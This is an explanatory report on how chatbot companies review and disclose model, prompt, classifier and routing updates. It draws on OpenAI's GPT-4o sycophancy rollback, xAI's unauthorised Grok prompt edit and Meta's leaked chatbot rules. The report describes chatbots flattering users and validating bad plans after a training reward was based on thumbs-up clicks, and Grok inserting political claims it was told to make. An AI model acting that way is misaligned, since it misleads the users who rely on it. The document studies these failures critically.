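# How companies test, approve and disclose updates to deployed chatbots, and who holds them to account

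## What changes when a chatbot is updated, and who decides

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model surrounded by other software, and the company that runs it changes both many times a year. An update is any change to a chatbot already in public use that can alter how it behaves, whether or not the company retrains the model. Companies announce some updates and give them version numbers, but they release others without doing either, and users learn of those from the chatbot's answers. A billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

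Suppose a paying ChatGPT user in San Francisco asks on 3 August 2026 whether she can cycle from the Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. She gets a "probably yes", a bulleted forecast of rain, wind and temperature, and a paragraph on coastal mist, cotton shirts and rip currents. When she asks again a week later, she gets a plain yes, a warning about the headwind and a suggestion to bring a light layer. OpenAI had switched to a new model on 6 August, and it advertised the model by printing these two styles of answer side by side.

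That case is easy to explain because OpenAI announced the switch, but others are harder. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* (20 August 2026), Graham Barlow described a casual chat about a television series in which ChatGPT swore before he did. His colleagues and people on Reddit had noticed the same thing. A change like that may come from new model weights, a rewritten system prompt, a looser safety classifier, different material from memory or search, a router choosing a different model, or less time spent on reasoning. These can all look the same to the user.

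### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The deepest layer of a chatbot is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and used to turn a prompt into a reply. Changing them requires more training, which makes this the slowest and most laborious kind of update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains that model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, which makes similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model then responds to prompts, and the training system rates the responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

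The ratings come from reward signals. OpenAI's include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Staff also have to decide how heavily each signal counts, which greatly affects the result. If thumbs-up clicks count for enough, and people click thumbs-up on flattery, training will produce flattery even though nobody writes an instruction to flatter people. A model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests is called sycophancy, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after release.

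OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small training adjustments that staff had first tested separately. Users often can't tell from an announcement whether the weights have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 10 February 2026 describe better "response style and quality" in GPT-5.2 Instant, then the company's fast everyday model, but don't specify which part of the system changed. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

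The system prompt consists of standing written instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. The company can edit it without training the model again. During the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night, but restoring the previous model took about 24 hours, starting on the Monday. A new prompt can change the chatbot's manner, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026. It can also supply facts. Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a suspension of two of the company's models that June, which happened too late to be in the training data.

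Outsiders can sometimes read this layer line by line, because Anthropic publishes the current and earlier prompts for its Claude apps. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared two of them and found a long new section on copyright. His archive also shows that Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Opus 4 twice without changing the model's name. The published text is incomplete, though. When Willison asked the chatbot about its tool for ending conversations, it described rules that don't appear on Anthropic's page and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but the detail in these rules suggests that they came from real instructions.

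Safety classifiers are separate programs, often small models themselves, that score a user's message or a draft reply so that the system can block or flag it. A company can retune one without touching the main model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of Microsoft's Azure service, which by default applies a content filter to GPT-5 models. OpenAI's own API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) serves the models without that filter, so the same weights behave differently on the two services. Classifiers may be the least visible layer, since a user who sees a refusal cannot tell what produced it. Abraham and Bucknall treat an undisclosed classifier change as a clear case of a silent update, a change that materially affects users but that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

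Memory is material from a user's earlier chats that the system adds to the model's input, and retrieval does the same with files and web pages. A company can alter answers for whole classes of accounts by changing a default. OpenAI brought its newer use of past chats to free users on 9 June 2026, five weeks after paying subscribers began to get it, according to an update note in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* for 25 August 2026 extend Claude's memory from chat to Cowork, another Anthropic product, with memory on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Users also change this layer by chatting, so two people can get different answers from the same model on the same day without any update. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) described a feature that lists the past chats and files behind an answer,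 which makes this layer easier to inspect than most. Memory also interacts with the model's weights, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A router picks which model answers. The company can redirect traffic between models it already runs without training a new one, and the user may notice only a change of pace or tone. In August 2025, OpenAI built GPT-5 around automatic switching between models. It then used the router for safety as well, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models and, from 3 October, to a retrained GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps only users who think to ask. On 14 September 2026, the company dropped automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers but kept it for safety,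 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

Finally, an update can change the default amount of reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and the company sets how long they do this. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the amount for two settings after observing that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced a third, Extended, which people select when they want slower and more careful work. It restored Extended 25 days later, on 4 February. In the meantime, users would have had trouble proving that anything was wrong, because an answer produced with less reasoning looks like any other, even though it is slightly more likely to be poor.

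### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who build on these models have some protection against changes to the weights, because they can request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that stays available under its own name until the company retires it. An alias is a stable name that the company can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes an alias for the Instant model ChatGPT currently uses, which changes regularly, and recommends GPT-5.5 for production use instead. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

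The name alone does not show whether a model ID is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot. Even a snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration under an existing model ID, but warns that changes to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the step that picks each next piece of text) occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

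People who use the chatbot itself mostly choose from product names. In June 2023, amid complaints that OpenAI's models were getting worse, the company's Logan Kilpatrick said that the models in the API were static. Willison (2023) pointed out that the statement did not mention ChatGPT, whose models he suspected changed far more often. One product name can still refer to more than one version. Since 6 August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has meant one version in ordinary chat and another in Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming.

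### How staff compare the old version with the new

An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's abilities or behaviour, usually a set of prompts with scored answers. If a candidate fails a blocking evaluation, the release stops; the results of other evaluations are only recorded. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. The company also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.

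In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage. Such a test is good at measuring what users like in the short term but poor at detecting whether an agreeable answer talked someone into a bad decision, because these measures don't record the decision.

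Expert testing partly fills that gap. OpenAI staff who know the Model Spec well interact with the candidate model and judge how it behaves, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Their judgment may conflict with the quantitative results, in which case someone has to decide which to follow.

### The people involved

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, leads the product side at OpenAI, and his team wants people to find the chatbot useful and to come back. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reported that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more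 daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. It wants ChatGPT to have a character that people both trust and enjoy, and it argues from experience and taste, which are hard to measure. When the team objected to the proposed GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI released it anyway.

Safety staff look for harm, including harm too rare to affect an average. After GPT-5 came out, the team under Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that this was equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include seven such people, and click data would not identify them.

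Lawyers want to keep the company out of court and its public statements defensible, but they leave fewer traces of their influence. The best hint is the copyright section in Claude's prompt, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, which is a reasonable inference but not a confirmed fact.

The chief executive is responsible for both growth and safety, often announces updates, and also receives complaints. In March 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman received several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked a few deputies to look into it. By October he was saying publicly that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax the chatbot's manner again.

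A board safety committee, where a company has one, is furthest from the work of updating a chatbot. Its members want assurance that management tests for severe harm and tells them when something fails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries follow the April 2025 decision from the engineers' candidate versions through the A/B test and the vibe check to release, and their story mentions no lawyer or board director.

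### Why an update differs from a launch

Unlike a new model that people pick from a menu, an update reaches people who are already using the chatbot and did not choose the change. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer ones. On 5 May, OpenAI replaced the default model, which it described as the "daily driver" for hundreds of millions of people. To the engineers that was a new model, but to someone in the middle of a long conversation about a divorce it was an update. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend.

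Updates are also frequent. OpenAI's announcements between 22 January and 7 October 2026 include at least eight changes to the model or prompt used for everyday chat, about one every five weeks, not counting changes to memory, routing or reasoning time.

Formal safety procedures developed around major launches, which are rarer than routine updates. As of May 2025, OpenAI wrote system cards, its published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, for "big new launches". It reserved its checks for severe dangers, such as bioweapons, for models that might be among the most capable. Abraham and Bucknall observe a similar slant in outside rules, whose obligations apply mainly to the model, while many changes after release are made to the software around it. OpenAI's practice has since changed somewhat. It referred readers of its August 2026 update to a system card, and said it had added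 evaluations of how its models treat users under 18.

Companies have a fair case for reviewing updates more lightly than launches, because many updates fix problems. The GPT-5 Instant update of October 2025 trained the model to recognise people in distress and point them to help. If every update had needed a full launch review, those people would have kept talking to the older version until the review was finished.

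## How a company decides how much review a change needs

If a company reviews small updates less thoroughly than launches, it has to decide which updates count as small. That decision determines which tests staff run, who has to approve the release and whether the company announces it. The rules companies publish for making this decision deal mostly with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

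Suppose OpenAI is considering whether to release a new frontier model and whether to make ChatGPT's answers shorter. The new model falls under the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a published policy on which severe risks OpenAI tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Staff run automated tests of dangerous capabilities and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and can request deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI publishes its findings for major deployments.

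The framework requires none of this for the shorter answers, though staff may still try them in an A/B test or by hand.

A new risk classification can immediately lead to stricter monitoring. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Until then, it had required this only in training and evaluations.

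### What triggers a fresh evaluation

OpenAI's framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless the company has already documented safeguards for the resulting risks. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

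OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that qualify:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, that substantially extends what such systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

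Only the last two are likely to cover a chatbot update. The last is also partly circular, because staff must notice an unexpected increase before they know that the update needs the tests designed to measure it. A footnote sets the default the other way, so that a fine-tuned version of a model that did not reach the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but only if someone brings them to the group.

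These rules may soon change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to Astra on 1 September 2026, but the company had announced two weeks earlier that it would revise the framework.

Under a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI also promises a new risk assessment and, as appropriate, an updated report when it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Further training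 that materially changes a model's capabilities could be such a case. The provision closest to an everyday ChatGPT update is optional: the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, including when it releases an updated model.

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it offers to the public. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose catastrophic risks it has already analysed. A similar rule covers models that it uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether any deployment plans need to change.

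If a company tests only changes that meet a list of criteria, ten small updates may each look too minor to test. A scheduled review will still cover their combined effect, but a change made the day after one review can go unexamined until the next. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

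Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025 that centre on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's focused testing on the company's most powerful models and on unusually large jumps in ability. Meta's February 2025 framework covered catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework went somewhat further into ordinary behaviour by setting a limit on dishonesty, though a lenient one for a product that people use to look things up. Models should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures them to contradict the answers they otherwise give.

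All of this leaves companies much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Still, vague wording matters for updates because each company decides what "significantly more capable" means, and outsiders rarely see the updates it judged to be below that threshold.

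### Changes in behaviour that trigger nothing

Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor Anthropic's policy requires a new evaluation if an update leaves a chatbot's dangerous capabilities the same. This is true even if the update makes the chatbot more flattering, colder towards people in distress, quicker to guess or more willing to play a romantic partner.

OpenAI's omission is deliberate. The company tracks a risk under its framework only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that encourages delusions over several months, whether in one user or in a small fraction of its many users, doesn't fit that description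 well.

In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse, and that it was still studying models' effects on emotional well-being. The 2026 governance framework again covers part of the subject, as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI applies the term mainly to influence operations and election interference. It describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

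There is a good argument for keeping these frameworks narrow, since staff who review bioweapons risks would have less time for them if they also had to review every change of tone. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own policy, and covers other harms through its usage rules and its research on social effects. But there is no comparable public rule for when a change in everyday behaviour needs further review. That decision depends on internal procedures, which the company can alter without telling anyone.

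### A proposal with three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose a more detailed way to sort changes. A company would check a change against three triggers, each with its own consequence, instead of debating whether the change is "material".

Under the capability trigger, a change leads to a full re-evaluation if it shifts scores on a set of benchmarks by more than a fixed amount, significantly alters the chatbot's refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a new dangerous capability.

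Under the drift trigger, a company updates its public description of the chatbot when the chatbot's answers have changed enough. To measure the change, the company sends the same large set of prompts to the old and new versions and compares the answers. It can compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. It can also compare how often each version follows a required format, such as a table with fixed columns. Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so the threshold for updating the description has to be higher than the ordinary variation between two runs of the same version.

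The component trigger needs no measurement. The company records a change in a disclosure log within a fixed time whenever it modifies a system prompt, safety classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool permission, reasoning budget or tokenizer (the software that divides text into the pieces a model reads). This trigger covers most of the layers around the model, which the companies' own frameworks tend to leave out.

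Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much. This is a large gap, because the threshold determines whether the public gets too many notices or none. They also warn that companies may tune their systems to the test prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. Rotating the prompts, or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility, and reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reviewing changes.

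### Five changes under both systems

Some ordinary changes show how the two approaches differ. The "typical framework" in the table follows the common features of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

| Proposed change | Typical company framework | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|
| A length limit in the system prompt | No new evaluation | Logged disclosure, and updated documentation if the answers shift enough |
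| A new reward signal from user ratings | New evaluation only if dangerous capabilities may have risen significantly | Nothing automatic; documentation or re-evaluation if measured behaviour shifts enough |
| A lower reasoning default | No new evaluation | Logged disclosure, and re-evaluation if benchmark scores shift enough |
| A looser safety classifier | Review or later reporting if it guards against catastrophic misuse; otherwise none | Logged disclosure, and re-evaluation if refusals change significantly |
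| An alias moved to a new snapshot | New evaluation if the snapshot is significantly more capable and the company has not already assessed it | Documentation if behaviour drifts, and re-evaluation if capabilities or refusals change enough |

A length limit is usually a trivial change, but an instruction to keep answers under 100 words can remove the caveat from a medical answer or the last step from a piece of code. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 included both a length limit and a lower reasoning default. Under a typical framework, neither would prompt a new evaluation, because neither makes a model more dangerous.

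Another reason changes to reasoning defaults escape closer review is that OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities at a model's highest settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Lowering the default doesn't change that maximum, even if millions of people now get worse answers. Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger refers to a shift in scores without specifying a direction, so a steep enough fall could set it off as well as a rise.

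Whether the frameworks cover a change to the classifier depends on what it blocks. If it stops people from getting help with a pathogen, loosening it could make OpenAI's existing safeguards report inapplicable, which would bring the change back under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic would have to keep its practice in line with its last Risk Report or report any noteworthy change, generally in the next one. If the classifier instead stops sexual conversations with teenagers, neither company's framework applies. The component trigger would put both changes in the log.

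A company may move an alias to a new snapshot without any new training, and if it has already evaluated that snapshot, its framework requires no further review. But developers whose software calls the alias still get a different model. The drift trigger is meant for this case.

The new reward signal is the most troubling of the five changes. A company that starts rewarding answers for the thumbs-up clicks they receive changes the model's weights, which are not on Abraham and Bucknall's list of components. The change would therefore set off none of the three triggers unless the tests happened to detect its effects. A set of factual questions might well miss that a model has become too ready to agree with a user who plans to stop taking her medication. So the kind of change most likely to produce sycophancy gets the least certain treatment under both systems. Adding training signals to the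 list would close that gap with little extra work, though nobody could have learned from a log entry alone that the model had become sycophantic.

A log also records only the changes a company knows it made. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced reasoning time for ChatGPT's Extended setting. A log kept in good faith would have listed the two intended reductions but not this one, which only a comparison of answers or reasoning times would have revealed.

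### Who is able to make a change

A system for deciding how much review a change needs works only if changes go through it. Retraining is likely to, because it takes many people, but one employee with the right access can edit a system prompt in minutes.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about unrelated topics. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change bypassed its review process and violated its policies. It did not name the person responsible.

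xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders could read them and comment. It also promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures fit the failure reasonably well. The company already had a review process, so what it lacked was a technical barrier that made the process unavoidable. It had also had a warning. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

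A compulsory second reviewer would stop an employee acting alone, but might not stop a senior executive who can overrule the reviewer. Anthropic addresses a version of this problem in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to meet unilaterally. It argues that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, companies should guard against unauthorised changes to their models and use controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendations concern catastrophic harm rather than a chatbot's politics, but the same controls would also protect a system prompt.

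### Who approves the behaviour itself

Access controls can ensure that the right people approve a change, but not that they make the right decision. Meta's chatbot rules are an example. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, with rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to produce false information about a public figure if it acknowledged that the information was untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

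Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. Given the list of approvers, the passages are hard to treat as one writer's mistake. The case also shows a weakness in any review that tests a chatbot against a written standard. If the standard permits a flirtatious reply to a child, a chatbot that gives one will pass, however many tests the company runs.

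NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks, which human reviewers had previously done. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, along with any requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues. Internal documents that NPR saw suggested the company was also considering automating reviews in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

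Automated sorting can help because most product changes are minor, and reviewers who spend all day approving new button colours may be tired when a dangerous proposal arrives. But a system that sorts changes by questionnaire depends on answers from the team that wants to launch, and that team is unlikely to mention a risk it failed to foresee.

Within weeks of the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm. In January 2026 it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. But in October 2025 it had cut jobs in the organisation that reviewed product risks, telling staff that automation had reduced the need for manual review.

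### Urgent fixes

The strongest practical objection to heavier review is that it slows down repairs. If a chatbot is giving instructions for self-harm, the company should be able to fix it without waiting days for a committee to meet. Companies could also avoid small safety improvements if each one required a week of paperwork.

An emergency path can answer much of this objection. Two authorised people could release a fix at once, provided that staff carried out the normal review within a set number of days and withdrew the fix if it failed. Companies already use parts of this arrangement. Under OpenAI's incident plan, response teams contain a problem first and work on its root causes afterwards, though OpenAI promises a retrospective only "if needed". In 2024, Anthropic planned to respond to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) by adjusting the model's prompt when it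 couldn't patch the weakness immediately. Anthropic must also discuss in its Risk Reports whether its decisions to use certain models internally between reports still appear reasonable.

The fast path needs limits, or impatient teams will use it for everything. The simplest limit is to allow only changes that restore an earlier version or make a safeguard stricter. Adding a reward signal to raise engagement would not qualify, nor would loosening a classifier because users find it annoying. Stricter safeguards still need the later review because a hurried fix can also do harm. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of suicide would turn away people who are asking for help.

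Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would fit an emergency path, which they don't describe, because it lets a company make the change first and disclose it within a fixed period. The period would have to be short. OpenAI took 25 days to restore the Extended setting, so with a 30-day window it could have fixed the mistake before it had to disclose it.

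## Testing a candidate update and deciding to release it

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through offline evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and started withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May 2025 and an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries for The New York Times agree on most of the sequence of events, but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem.

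### From many candidates to one

Engineers first built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had more of what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call "fuzzier traits, like intuition". The recipes included new ways of using feedback from users, better memory and newer data.

OpenAI then ran the candidates through offline evaluations, which involve no users. These covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Only the handful of candidates with the best results on intelligence and safety went on to the A/B test. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for releases measured sycophancy.

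The only tests that could block a release were the safety evaluations, which dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The most advanced models also underwent tests for severe dangers and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Because the testing focused mostly on misuse, a candidate could pass all of it and still flatter an ordinary user by calling a bad plan brilliant.

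A test for sycophancy would have required no new science, since Anthropic had one in 2022. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where in training sycophancy arises, uses a common design. A model answers a factual question, and another model then argues against the answer in four increasingly forceful ways: a plain objection, an appeal to authority, a justification and a citation. The score is how often the tested model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In another of the study's tests, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. A grader then checks whether the answer matches the user's views.

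Either design could have missed the April update's best-known fault, extravagant praise. To catch it, a company needs prompts that invite praise, and the subject of those prompts matters too. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared chatbots and found more sycophancy in conversations about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. An evaluation made up mainly of office problems could therefore underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is when someone asks for advice about a marriage.

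The remaining candidates went into an A/B test with a small share of users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### What the new reward did in training

HH was trained partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI used to judge it. In April, OpenAI added a reward signal based on this data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and the other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

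This can happen even if staff test every change, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, because people seldom enjoy bad news. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more likely.

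Suppose two adjustments each shift 20 percentage points of weight away from the primary signal. Each passes when staff test it alone, but a model trained with both learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published its weights, and memory or fresher data would have affected the primary signal less directly. But the example fits the company's statement that the changes had looked beneficial individually and may together have been enough to make the model flatter users.

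OpenAI's two statements leave some doubt about how new its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter statement, mentions this feedback as if it were a normal part of teaching a model, but the postmortem describes it as a reward signal that the April update introduced. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them in some other form before.

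Using thumbs-up clicks in both training and testing made the A/B result less informative, because a model trained to get those clicks is likely to get more of them whether or not it has improved in other ways. The A/B test also used other measures, including return visits, but people may return to a flattering chatbot for the same reason that they click thumbs-up.

### The decision to release HH

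Before OpenAI released HH to everyone, its Model Behavior team tried the update and said it felt off. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. By OpenAI's account, the company could either release an update that had done well in evaluations and with users, or withhold it based only on the subjective opinions of some expert testers. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call".

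The decision to release HH was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Expert testers often dislike changes that users turn out to appreciate, and if any uneasy employee could stop a release, OpenAI might never improve ChatGPT's personality. The testers also had no measurement to weigh against the A/B result. But OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the testers were warning, however vaguely, that HH might break the company's own rules, as well as expressing a preference about tone.

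The two accounts differ in several places.

| Point | OpenAI's postmortem | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the tests | Lists expert testing before the A/B test | Place the "vibe check" after HH had won the A/B test |
| What testers objected to | Some worried about tone and style, and some thought the behaviour felt "slightly off"; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team objected to excessive validation and created a Slack channel about sycophancy |
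| Why HH won | Users who tried it liked it | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Cause in training | Several changes in combination, including the thumbs signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | A March version that Altman also considered sycophantic |

The most important difference between the two accounts is over what the testers said. The existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy is hard to reconcile with the statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged, but both can be true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the channel may have been part of that discussion without counting as a formal objection to HH. The Times article places the channel before the release in its narrative but gives no date for it. OpenAI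 had a reason to describe the warnings as vague, and employees may remember them as clearer than they were.

The order of the tests also matters. If the Model Behavior team tried HH only after it had won the A/B test, the team was objecting to a popular candidate that colleagues already expected to release. An earlier objection would have met less resistance and might have prompted someone to check the test results for flattery.

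### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when Altman announced it on X. Some users complained immediately. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to withdraw the update.

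OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous model, taking about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. HH was therefore available for less than a week. During the rollback, the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered in a makeshift war room in San Francisco to find the cause.

But the previous model, a late-March version called GG, had a similar problem. Altman complained in a public post that recent updates, including GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to return to an even earlier model because GG was better at maths, science and coding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in use, though a prompt affects answers less than further training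 does.

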